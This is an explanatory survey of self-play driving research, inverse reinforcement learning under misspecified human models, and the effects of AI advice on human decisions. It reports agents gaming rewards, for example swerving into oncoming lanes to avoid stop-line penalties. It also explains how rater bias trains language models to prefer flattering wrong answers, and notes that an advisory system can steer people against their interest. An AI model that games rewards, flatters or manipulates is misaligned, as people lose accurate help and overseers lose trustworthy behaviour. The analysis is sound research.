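On CARLA, the cars scored between 17 and 30, far below Gigaflow's 92 or more. Many of the violations came from the reward, which had no penalty for driving past stop or yield signs because the map doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had no need to give way to anyone. In 24% it did give way, but stopped before or after the sign, and in the remaining 14% it created a dangerous situation.

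In about 84% of the 110 red-light violations reviewed, the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training reward did not. In the other 16%, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the intersection. This avoided the penalty, which applied only to crossing the line.

A better reward could fix the red-light problem without any knowledge of people, for instance by penalizing a car for driving through the intersection on red. Yielding is harder to reward, because Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. They suggest learning it from human data. Most people can tell when another driver has yielded, even if they couldn't write a formula for it.

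Some of the gap has nothing to do with rewards or people. The networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The one that did better on Waymax trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. Many of that network's failures on Waymax were simple control errors, such as clipping the edge of the road.

The Tartu simulations also show how much a driver's safety depends on the other driver. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the weights were evenly distributed, such a driver should be present in only 19% of pairs (1 − 0.9²). A careless driver made a collision more likely almost regardless of how careful the other driver was.

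### Anchoring self-play to human driving

According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a key challenge for self-play is keeping agents human-like while they pursue the task. One remedy is to penalize agents for departing from human play, as Bakhtin and colleagues did in Diplomacy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied this penalty to driving in 2024 and called the method human-regularized PPO (PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). Their simulator was slow, and 140 million training steps took five days.

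Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the idea with 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one graphics processor. They first trained a clone, τ, on a small amount of recorded driving. Then they trained the agent, π, by self-play with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and a penalty of

λ·D(τ ‖ π).

This reverses the order of the two policies in the Diplomacy and Hanabi penalty, so the penalty is largest when the agent almost never does something that people often do. Suppose people give way half the time in some situation and the agent does so 1% of the time. The divergence is then 1.61, compared with 0.64 in the other order.

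The researchers tested each agent in 10,000 new scenes where the other road users followed recordings of real traffic.

| Human driving used | Trips completed safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, mainly imitation | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

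Anchoring self-play to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder, with 2% involving a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 23% without the anchor. The anchored cars kept longer following distances and gave way more often at intersections.

The anchor also has drawbacks. The cars left the road about twice as often, and with only ten minutes of data they completed fewer trips safely than with no data. Trips also took longer, 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8, though this was closer to the pace of the recorded drivers. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the rate of at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, still lower than for the other methods.

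It is not clear how much of the benefit comes from knowing about people and how much from driving more slowly. The reward for the agent without an anchor covered only arriving, colliding and leaving the road, so it gave the agent no incentive to drive smoothly or keep its distance. Gigaflow's reward penalizes harsh driving and straying from the lane. The experiment shows that a little human data can replace some reward design, but it does not show that the data adds anything to a well-designed reward.

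*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger anchor, a reference model trained on recorded traffic. For each road user, the model assigns a probability to each of 200 short movements the road user could make next. It receives the whole scene as input, while the agent receives only its own surroundings. Training rewards the agent for movements the model rates as likely and penalizes it when its overall pattern of choices differs from the model's.

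On a later version of the realism test, plain self-play scored 0.710, human-regularized PPO 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766 but ran about ten times slower. Most of SPACeR's gain came from the penalty, and rewarding likely movements added little. An agent trained with a much smaller reference model scored 0.732, even though that model scored only 0.636 itself, so the agent is not simply copying it.

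SPACeR's main computational burden is running the large reference model during training. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, this is why training stopped at a billion steps. In the main experiment, pedestrians and cyclists also followed human recordings during training, so the reference model was not the only source of human data.

Chang and colleagues found flaws in the realism test too. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, while their agent drove straight. Both choices were reasonable, but the agent lost points for not matching the recording. If sensor errors make a recorded car appear to hit something, an agent can gain points by doing the same.

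### More results from 2026

In July 2026, researchers at Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, reported in *TerraZero* that self-play without human demonstrations had reached the top of two planning benchmarks, nuPlan's standard test and a collection of rare situations (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that the cars learned, without explicit supervision, to drive on the left in cities where people do. But the simulator penalizes driving against a lane's direction, so the map and the reward together already contain that convention. The researchers also add rule-based road users, such as jaywalking pedestrians, which are in effect hand-written human models.

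*DriveZero* (2026), a September report from the carmaker Xiaomi, compares self-play with training a single car among vehicles that don't learn. Those vehicles followed recordings in half of the training scenes and mostly used the intelligent driver model in the other half. In the self-play version, the network being trained also drove up to ten of the other vehicles. Averaged over six nuPlan tests, the single car scored 93.01 and the best self-play version scored 93.11. Three other self-play versions scored between 92.2 and 92.4, so self-play had no consistent advantage.

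Xiaomi's researchers attribute this to the benchmark, whose rule-based traffic doesn't reward a car for handling natural interactions well. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. On the benchmark, a replay of the original driver's trip scores only 80 out of 100 when rule-based vehicles replace the surrounding traffic, compared with 94 for Xiaomi's car. The replay presumably loses points because it can't respond to traffic that now behaves differently. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well people drive, and a high score is weak evidence that a car would interact well with human drivers.

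### What each kind of traffic can show

These results come from different kinds of simulated traffic, and most of them reveal little about how a car would do with people.

| Surrounding traffic | Has human habits | Responds to the car | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | No | Yes | Gigaflow's 3 million km |
| Rule-based vehicles | Very few | Yes, by formula | CARLA, Waymax, nuPlan's reactive tests |
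| Replayed people | Yes | No | Cornelisse and colleagues' main test |
| Responsive people | Yes | Yes | Public roads, driving simulators with human participants |

Testing a car with copies of itself and rule-based vehicles can show that it is competent, but not that it has learned human conventions. A car that fails these tests is not ready to drive among people.

Replayed traffic contains those conventions, so it is a more direct test. It also favors cars that drive like the person in the recording. The other drivers were reacting to that person, so a car that moves exactly as that person did will never hit them unless the recorded driver did. A car that goes a second earlier may hit someone who would have slowed down in reality. Cornelisse and colleagues reduce this problem by counting at-fault collisions separately, but an agent trained with a human anchor still has an advantage in such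 a test. They also found that agents trained with replayed traffic had even fewer at-fault collisions with it (0.2% to 0.3%) but more when driving with copies of themselves.

Chang and colleagues propose using their own agents as more responsive traffic for testing driving programs. They scored 38 programs in this traffic and compared the results with scores from replayed traffic. The two sets of scores agreed less than when a leading imitation model controlled the traffic. Chang and colleagues take the lower agreement as a sign of realism, since their agents react and recordings don't. But unrealistic traffic could also lower the agreement.

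We can only learn whether a car and a human driver will understand each other by testing the car with people who can react to it. Cusumano-Towner, Sisask, Chang, Cornelisse and their colleagues tested their cars only in simulations without human drivers, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question whether their work will transfer to real roads. In the game Overcooked, rankings based on a human proxy sometimes reversed when real people played, so simulated driving results may not predict how these methods would rank on the road.

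Some companies already use self-play for vehicles on real roads. *DriveZero* describes self-play as Xiaomi's configuration for real-world deployment, because real drivers respond to a car in ways that recordings and formulas don't. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a way to prepare autonomous trucks for rare and dangerous moments. These decisions show that engineers find the method useful, but not that it makes human data unnecessary.

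Crash records from deployed vehicles would not answer the question by themselves. A deployed car also depends on its sensors, so a crash may result from a missed cyclist rather than a misunderstood convention. *Pictura* (2026) notes that earlier self-play agents relied on exact information about their surroundings that few if any on-board sensors can supply. Crashes are also so rare that, at the American average of one per 829,000 km, a fleet would have to drive about 83 million km to record 100.

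### A test that would settle the matter

A direct test would compare three cars with the same network, map and amount of training. The first would train by self-play with random reward weights, as in Gigaflow. The second would add an anchor based on a few hours of human driving. The third would use no human data, but its reward would be tuned to make it drive as slowly and smoothly as the second. The third car is needed because the anchor might help only by making the car more cautious.

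People would then meet these cars in a driving simulator, without knowing which vehicles were automated. The scenes should include merges, narrow gaps and left turns across traffic, where drivers have to work out who goes first. Some should depend on local habits that are not in the traffic code, since designers can write official rules into the reward. Researchers could count how often a person has to brake hard and how often both drivers stop and wait. They could also measure lost time, which should be recorded separately for people and automated cars because a car can gain time by forcing others to give way.

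Such a study would not have to be very large. If people had to brake hard in 10% of encounters with one car and 5% with another, about 430 encounters with each car would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somewhat more encounters would be needed if each person took part in several. If the anchored car did better than both others, and still did after much more self-play, the human data would be providing something that more self-play does not. If the car trained by self-play alone did equally well in scenes its designers had not prepared for, that would be strong evidence that driving doesn't require a model learned from people.

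## Working out what people want when the model of them is wrong

In Overcooked and the driving simulators, the designers wrote the reward. The agents had to predict what people would do, but they didn't have to find out what people wanted. A household robot or personal assistant has no predefined reward, so it has to infer its owner's goals from what the owner does. Researchers call this reward inference, and its main form is inverse reinforcement learning.

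### Reading goals from choices

Most methods build on Bayes' rule. If R is a reward that the person might have, then

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R)·P(R).

The prior, P(R), is how plausible a reward R was before the observer saw anything. The likelihood, P(actions | R), is how probable the person's actions would be if R were correct. To calculate the likelihood, the observer needs a human model, which is a rule that predicts actions from a reward. The observer therefore can't infer goals without a human model, and a wrong model distorts what it learns from every action.

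In Kwon and colleagues' tower task, for example, people working with a robot arm built the stable tower in 75% of trials, although it earned 20 points and the unstable one averaged 21. Suppose an observer doesn't know what the towers are worth to these people and assumes the people are noisily rational. By the formula behind the hidden-reward lemma, their choices imply that the stable tower is worth ln(0.75/0.25)/θ = ln 3/θ points more than the unstable one. With θ = 1, the observer concludes that the stable tower is worth 1.1 points more, when it is really worth one point less.

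More data makes this worse. Suppose the observer starts out 90% sure that the person only wants points, and gives a 10% probability to a liking for the stable tower that is strong enough to explain the 75%. With θ = 1, a noisily rational person who wanted points would build the stable tower only 27% of the time. The observer's belief changes as follows:

| Towers built | Stable ones | Probability of a liking for the stable tower |
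|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 3 | 45% |
| 8 | 6 | 86% |
| 12 | 9 | 98% |

If the observer assumes that people choose more noisily, this only delays its mistake. Even at θ = 0, where it assumes that a person who wants points chooses at random, the observer is 95% sure of the wrong explanation after 40 towers.

Suppose the robot learns to hold the cups so that the unstable tower can't fall. That tower is now worth 105 points instead of 21. If the robot has inferred that the person likes the stable tower, it will keep helping to build that one, and the person will earn 85 fewer points each time. Someone who was only avoiding a collapse would not want this, whether their caution was a bias or a preference. A robot that used prospect theory to model the person would have attributed the earlier choices to the risk, and it would switch towers once the risk was gone.

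A noisily rational observer could also get this case right if its designer had let the reward depend on the points earned instead of the type of tower. To explain the same choices, the observer would have to assume that 105 points are worth only about 94.5 to the person (0.2 × 94.5 = 18.9, which is 1.1 less than 20). That is still far more than 20. The result therefore depends on what the designer assumes people can care about, as well as on how the designer assumes they choose.

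### Any goal fits any behavior

It might seem that an observer could avoid all this by inferring the goal and the bias together from enough behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't. Consider someone who always builds the stable tower. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
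|---|---|
| Points | Avoids risk even when the risk pays |
| Stable towers | Perfectly |
| Unstable towers | Always takes the worst option |
| Nothing | Builds stable towers by reflex |

Armstrong and Mindermann call a rule that turns a reward into behavior a planner. They prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behavior whatever reward it receives. (The hidden-reward lemma instead fixes the planner and varies the reward.) Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, the loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the behavior.

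Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that we can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior, which is how scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same data. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do is a million characters long. An explanation has to reproduce the same behavior, so it can't be much shorter. Adding "and this person wants to do exactly that" takes one more line, so the resulting explanation is about as simple as any can be. The same is true if the added line is "this person hates everything they do" or "this person wants nothing".

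A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers change what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected their bids, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to include such details, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones. They do prove that simplicity can't separate the true explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses as badly as possible, because two minus signs are enough to turn one into the other.

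The proofs depend on a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. They also don't rule out inferring goals, which people do every day, often agreeing with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a sensible choice, and that nobody could have learned these from behavior alone. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that statements about what is never imply what ought to be.

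### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

One remedy is to build the biases that psychologists already know about into the model of the person. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how randomly they act, how impatient they are and whether they foresee their own temptations. The program models impatience by dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. It then finds which of these possible people best fit the observed actions.

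In one test, a walker ate at a donut shop on two trips out of three. On the other trip, the walker took a longer route that avoided the donut shop and ate at the vegetarian cafe. The longer route makes sense for someone who prefers the cafe but expects to give in to donuts on the shorter one, so the walker may prefer the cafe despite eating there less often. The program assigned a 59% probability to this preference, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same trips thought the walker preferred the cafe. Both figures are close to an even split, as they should be after three trips. Agreement with human judges is limited evidence that the program was right, because the judges may make the same mistakes, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to test such programs.

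Building in the wrong bias can be as harmful as building in none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. An assistant whose only model of bias was impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

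A second remedy is to use evidence other than behavior. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that she will lose. The two goals are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Knowing whether she judged her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner would show which goal she had. But reading this from her brain would require knowing which brain activity represents what.

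An observer could instead watch Alice when she knows what Bob holds, or ask her what she wants. Both help in practice, but both rely on further assumptions, for instance that she answers honestly and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently when the order of the questions changes.

### Learning the biases

Shah and colleagues tried a third remedy: learning from data how people plan. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also needed a way to rule out the mirror-image explanation, in which the person wants the opposite and plans so badly that they act the same way. One version of their method first trains a neural network on tasks where the goal is known, to learn how the person turns goals into actions. The other version has no known goals and assumes instead that people are nearly rational.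 It starts with a network trained to plan well, then adjusts the network and the inferred goals together to fit what the person does.

The test used 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people, who had to reach valuable squares on small maps. Some were impatient, some planned only a few steps ahead, and others overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would work. Half the types of demonstrator also made random errors in their choices. The researchers inferred a reward from each demonstration, planned the best route for that reward, and measured what share of the maximum true reward the route earned.

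| How the network learned to plan | Share of possible reward, average of all demonstrators |
|---|---|
| From perfectly rational demonstrators | 67% |
| From noisily rational demonstrators | 80% |
| From the biased demonstrators, with some goals known | 90% |
| From good play, then from the biased demonstrators | 86% |

Learning the biases therefore worked better than either usual assumption. Without good play as its starting point, the last method earned about 3%, so it needed the assumption that people are nearly rational.

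Shah and colleagues were nonetheless disappointed, because neural networks plan only approximately. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, an exact planning program recovered 98% of the possible reward and the networks about 87%. They concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their full results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact planner averaged only 72% over all the demonstrators, because it did very badly with some of those who made random errors (9% for one type). It beat the learned planners when its assumptions roughly held, but they were much safer when those assumptions failed. Better networks would reduce the loss from approximate planning, but learning biases would still require the extra assumptions.

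### How wrong can the model be?

No human model will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much harm an error does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) show which errors are harmless when the observer uses the noisily rational model. Suppose the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action, and every action has some chance of occurring. The inferred reward then leads to the right best policy, for any reward the person might have, if and only if the best action is always the one the person takes most often. The person's mistakes need not follow the noisily rational formula.

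Drivers who took the clearly better option in 93% of trials meet this condition, but the tower builders, who chose the better tower only a quarter of the time, do not. An observer that assumes people are perfectly rational has no such tolerance for error.

The condition guarantees only that the observer finds the best policy. An assistant that can't carry out that policy also needs to know which of the others the person would prefer. The observer is guaranteed to find the whole ranking only if people follow the noisily rational formula exactly, though its value of θ can be wrong.

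### A small error, a large mistake

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. They measure the error in the model by KL divergence and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. Their observer picks the reward with the highest likelihood.

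Their first, discouraging result is that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behavior in every situation and still lead to a reward error of more than half the maximum. In an example based on theirs, a person turns a dial to somewhere between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether high or low settings are better. The observer sees a single setting, 0.9, and infers that the person likes high settings. But suppose people who like very low settings are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a trillionth-wide interval around 0.9. They still land there less than once in a thousand tries, so the model describes their behavior well overall. Yet seeing 0.9 is now evidence that the person likes low settings, and the observer concludes the opposite.

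Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to match the very actions that the observer happened to see. Their second result rules these cases out by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising the value of a goal makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. It also means that behavior always responds noticeably to a change in the reward. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

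(2/c)·D,

where D is the average divergence between the person's behavior and the model, and c measures how strongly the likelihood curves as the reward changes. With c = 0.2, a divergence of 0.01 allows an expected squared error of 0.1, which corresponds to an error of about 0.3 in the parameter. Reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces that error tenfold.

This bound is useful only if c is not too small. If a noisily rational person with θ = 1 chooses the first of two options with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). This is 0.19 for a 75–25 split but 0.001 for someone who chooses the same option 99.9% of the time, which makes the bound 2,000 times the divergence. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself when the observer is wrong about how much someone discounts the future, but this bound is very loose. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount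 factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of about 11. To diverge that much from a person who always takes the same action, the model would have to give that action a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. On small maps, simulated people who were too impatient, or who underestimated the risk of slipping, had to choose between a nearby reward and a more distant goal. The error in the inferred value of the goal stayed small when the model of the person was nearly right and grew steadily as the model got worse. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, when simulated players misjudged the engines or were still learning.

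Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on these games and treated it as true human behavior. As they mixed more of the clone into a model of a near-perfect player, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. But the test was designed so that every step brought the model closer to the clone, while a real research team may fix one bias and leave another untouched. The observer also had to infer only one number in each of these experiments.

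### The case for high sensitivity

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but leaves the person's preferences the same. Two tiny rewards can also be almost identical yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Their measure, the STARC distance, compares the rankings and is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the orders are opposite. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

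By this measure, no human model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward can guarantee anything if its predictions are even slightly off. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 10.01 to a noisily rational person with θ = 1. The person chooses the better one 50.25% of the time. If the values were swapped, the person would choose that same option 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking, which gives a distance of 1.

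In this example the person loses only 0.01 points from the mistake, and the STARC distance doesn't reflect such differences in scale. But someone who chooses very randomly, with θ = 0.01, would produce the same nearly even split if one option were worth one point more than the other, so such a split doesn't always mean that the options are close in value.

Skalse and Abate also show that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a reward no better than an unrelated one. This can happen because some rewards include something that works like a loan. Suppose a person gains 900 points on entering a room and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. To someone who multiplies the value of each later step by 0.9, the loss counts as 900 and cancels the gain, so the loan has no effect on behavior. With a factor of 0.91, the loss counts as 910 and the person is 10 points worse off. If everything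 else in the task is worth a point or two, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor outweighs the person's real goals. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward, but their 2024 paper shows that this is not guaranteed. A similar result holds for errors about how actions affect the world.

### Do the results conflict?

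The two groups' theorems are compatible because they answer different questions.

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's 2024 results |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A family in which the data single out one reward | Any reward, or a very broad set |
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Type of guarantee | Average over possible data sets | Must hold for every reward in the set |

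Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude the rewards that cause the trouble. Adding the same constant to every reward, or adding a loan that cancels out, doesn't change a person's behavior. The likelihood is flat in those directions, so it can be strongly log-concave (c > 0) only when the designer has already narrowed the possible rewards to a family without such directions, for example by fixing everything except the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues never establish how often it holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task where it fails.

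Skalse and Abate count a model as unsafe if it fails for even one reward, however strange. They acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, and that it would be useful to know how likely a large error is. Few people want anything that resembles a loan of 1,000 points for entering a room. But a designer who excludes strange rewards has to be sure that the true reward is still in the set, which is easy for a landing pad but hard for a household.

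The practical disagreement is about which case is typical. Hong and colleagues' experiments are the better guide for a narrow task with a few unknown numbers, where improving the human model should help. But nobody has shown that a nearly correct model is good enough for an assistant that has to learn what someone wants from life in general.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer has the right model of the person's errors.

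Suppose one option is worth 1 point and another is worth either 2 or 10. A perfectly rational person always takes the second, so the choice doesn't reveal whether it is worth 2 or 10. A noisily rational person with θ = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 2 and 99.99% of the time if it is worth 10, so how often the person makes mistakes shows how strongly they prefer the better option.

Systematic errors can also help an observer infer what a person wants. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver has to merge between two cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges regardless of how much they want to go fast. One who plans only three steps ahead merges if they care little about speed, but otherwise tries to overtake by going off the road. The observer knows how far ahead the driver plans and has to infer which of four possible rewards the driver has. It learns almost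 nothing from watching the far-sighted driver, but watching the short-sighted one tells it about as much as narrowing the four possibilities to two would.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random tasks with 64 possible rewards. Seven of them, including optimism, impatience and random error, could make people's behavior reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behavior would, at the right strength and with enough data. The exception was a simple version of prospect theory, so the result may not apply to the tower builders, whose caution prospect theory is meant to describe.

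The benefit disappears if the model is wrong. When the observer treated people with systematic biases as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. With 64 equally likely rewards, an observer that keeps its prior gives the true one a probability of 1/64, but one that misreads the evidence can become nearly certain of something false. For instance, a short-sighted person on a map walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away for them to consider. An observer that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

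This agrees with Hong and colleagues' experiments, where errors in the reward became large when the model was far off. Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model is often enough. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed random error, even when it confused a steep discount with a fixed planning horizon, two forms of short-sightedness. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and each had only one bias. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

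### People who are still learning

A person's errors can also change over time. Someone using a new coffee machine may make weak coffee for a week because they press the wrong buttons, and an observer that doesn't account for learning will infer that they like weak coffee. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They consider learners whose choices become, on average over time, about as good as the best fixed strategy, and learners that gradually approach noisily rational behavior. For each kind, they prove that some methods of inferring the reward come with guarantees and that in other settings no guarantee is possible.

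The idea that people improve with practice is itself a normative assumption. It lets an observer give later choices more weight and rule out the possibility that practice makes people worse at getting what they want. But it doesn't help with biases that practice leaves unchanged.

### Ratings of language models

Reward inference is also a common step in training language models. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score each answer. The usual method assumes that raters choose between the answers as the noisily rational model predicts, with the scores as rewards and θ = 1. It treats disagreement among raters as random error. If the raters share a bias, the reward model learns it as part of what people want.

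Suppose one answer is correct but blunt, and another is flattering and wrong. If 60% of raters choose the flattering one, its score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Hiring more raters would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the raters' bias. The language model is then trained to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behavior, like the penalty that keeps game-playing agents close to human play. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before, a penalty of λ = 0.1 makes it give the flattering one 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it.

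A developer could add a term for flattery to the human model, as Evans and colleagues did for impatience, and subtract its effect from the scores. But some people value a kind answer for its own sake, and the ratings don't show how much of the 60% is a mistake. Showing the same raters which answer is correct can help. Those who then change their minds probably made an error the first time, while those who keep their choice may care more about the tone.

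### Testing inference with known goals

Experiments with real people rarely settle such questions because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers don't know what the participants want and so can't check the answer. Researchers could get around this by assigning the goals. They could pay people for points in many small tasks, give different people different scoring rules, and hide the rules from the observer. The tasks should include risk, delay and unfamiliar controls, so that several biases appear together. Each observer would then use the reward it had inferred to act for the person in a changed task, such as one where the tower can't fall. Researchers would measure error by the money the person lost, which avoids the argument over how to compare rewards.

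The observers should include a noisily rational one, one with known biases and one that learns biases from data. Researchers would also have to make the human models wrong in several ways, instead of only moving them toward the right answer. Hong and colleagues' optimism would be supported if losses shrank steadily as the models improved, even with many different possible scoring rules. If some nearly correct models still caused large losses, Skalse and Abate's worst cases would be a practical problem. If such failures occurred in 1% of tasks, testing about 300 independent tasks would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

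Payment can't replace everything people care about, and some participants will value finishing early more than another few cents. The same design would work for raters of language models if the questions had known answers and pay depended on choosing the correct one. Comparing these raters with unpaid ones would help show how much people still favor flattery when they have a reason to resist it.

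## Advising and influencing people with an accurate model of them

A robot that predicts which cup someone will reach for can keep its arm out of the way. A system that advises someone must make a harder prediction, because its advice affects what the person does next. The assistant in the T-shaped maze, for example, had to predict whether a forgetful person would still remember a reminder at the turn. A system that can make such predictions can choose words and actions to produce a particular response, whether or not that response is good for the person.

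### When accurate advice does harm

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when advice from an AI system improves a person's decisions. Let H be what the person already knows and A the system's advice. They prove that

benefit of the advice = v(A | H) − misuse penalty.

The first term is what a perfect reasoner who already knew H would gain from hearing A. The penalty is the average loss from the person deciding differently than that reasoner would. If the penalty is larger than the gain, the person would have done better without the advice, even if it was accurate.

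The gain depends on what the person already knows. Suppose 0.1% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient and the other's verdict is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient using different evidence, the chance is 83%. A program that reads the same X-ray as an expert adds much less, however accurate it is.

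Any bias can cause the penalty. Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, in which people treat two sources as independent although both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor and a program read the same X-ray to check for a disease that had a 50% chance of being present beforehand. The X-ray favors the disease by odds of e to 1, or log-odds of 1. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L), so the doctor and the program should each be 73% confident that the disease is present. The program's agreement adds no new evidence, so the doctor should stay at 73%. A doctor who counts the X-ray twice adds the two log-odds to get 2 and becomes 88% confident.

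To find out when this bias outweighs the value of the advice, Amin and colleagues consider someone estimating an unknown number. The person and the system each average a set of clues, and the more clues a source has, the higher its precision, τ. A coefficient λ gives the share of the system's clues that the person already has. With correlation neglect, the person's expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

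Here τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the person and the system, and τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The table shows the formula's results when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person already has two-thirds of the system's clues. The person's error without advice is 0.500.

| System's precision | Value of the advice | Misuse penalty | Error with advice | System's error alone | Best choice |
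|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.510 | 0.769 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.481 | 0.500 | Person with advice |
| 1.4 | 0.085 | 0.041 | 0.456 | 0.417 | System alone |

Amin and colleagues call these three outcomes impairment, complementarity and automation. If the person has less than half of the system's clues, advice always helps. Above half, advice from a weak system does harm. In this example, when the person has more than three-quarters of the clues, the advised person is never the best choice.

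They conclude that automation is inevitable if systems keep improving and people don't get better at using them. But in the last row, a person who used the advice perfectly would have an error of 0.415, slightly below the system's own. The case for removing the person therefore depends on a bias that training or better presentation might correct. It also assumes that the system's objective is to reduce the error the person cares about.

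The framework is purely theoretical, though the researchers cite an experiment in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse. Measuring λ in a real hospital would be difficult because nobody records which clues a doctor has noticed.

### Presenting only what is new

An adviser that models correlation neglect can leave out the evidence the person already has. Suppose the program has also seen a blood test that the doctor has not. The table compares reporting the program's overall confidence with reporting only the evidence from the blood test. In both cases, the doctor adds the log-odds the program reports to the log-odds of 1 from the X-ray.

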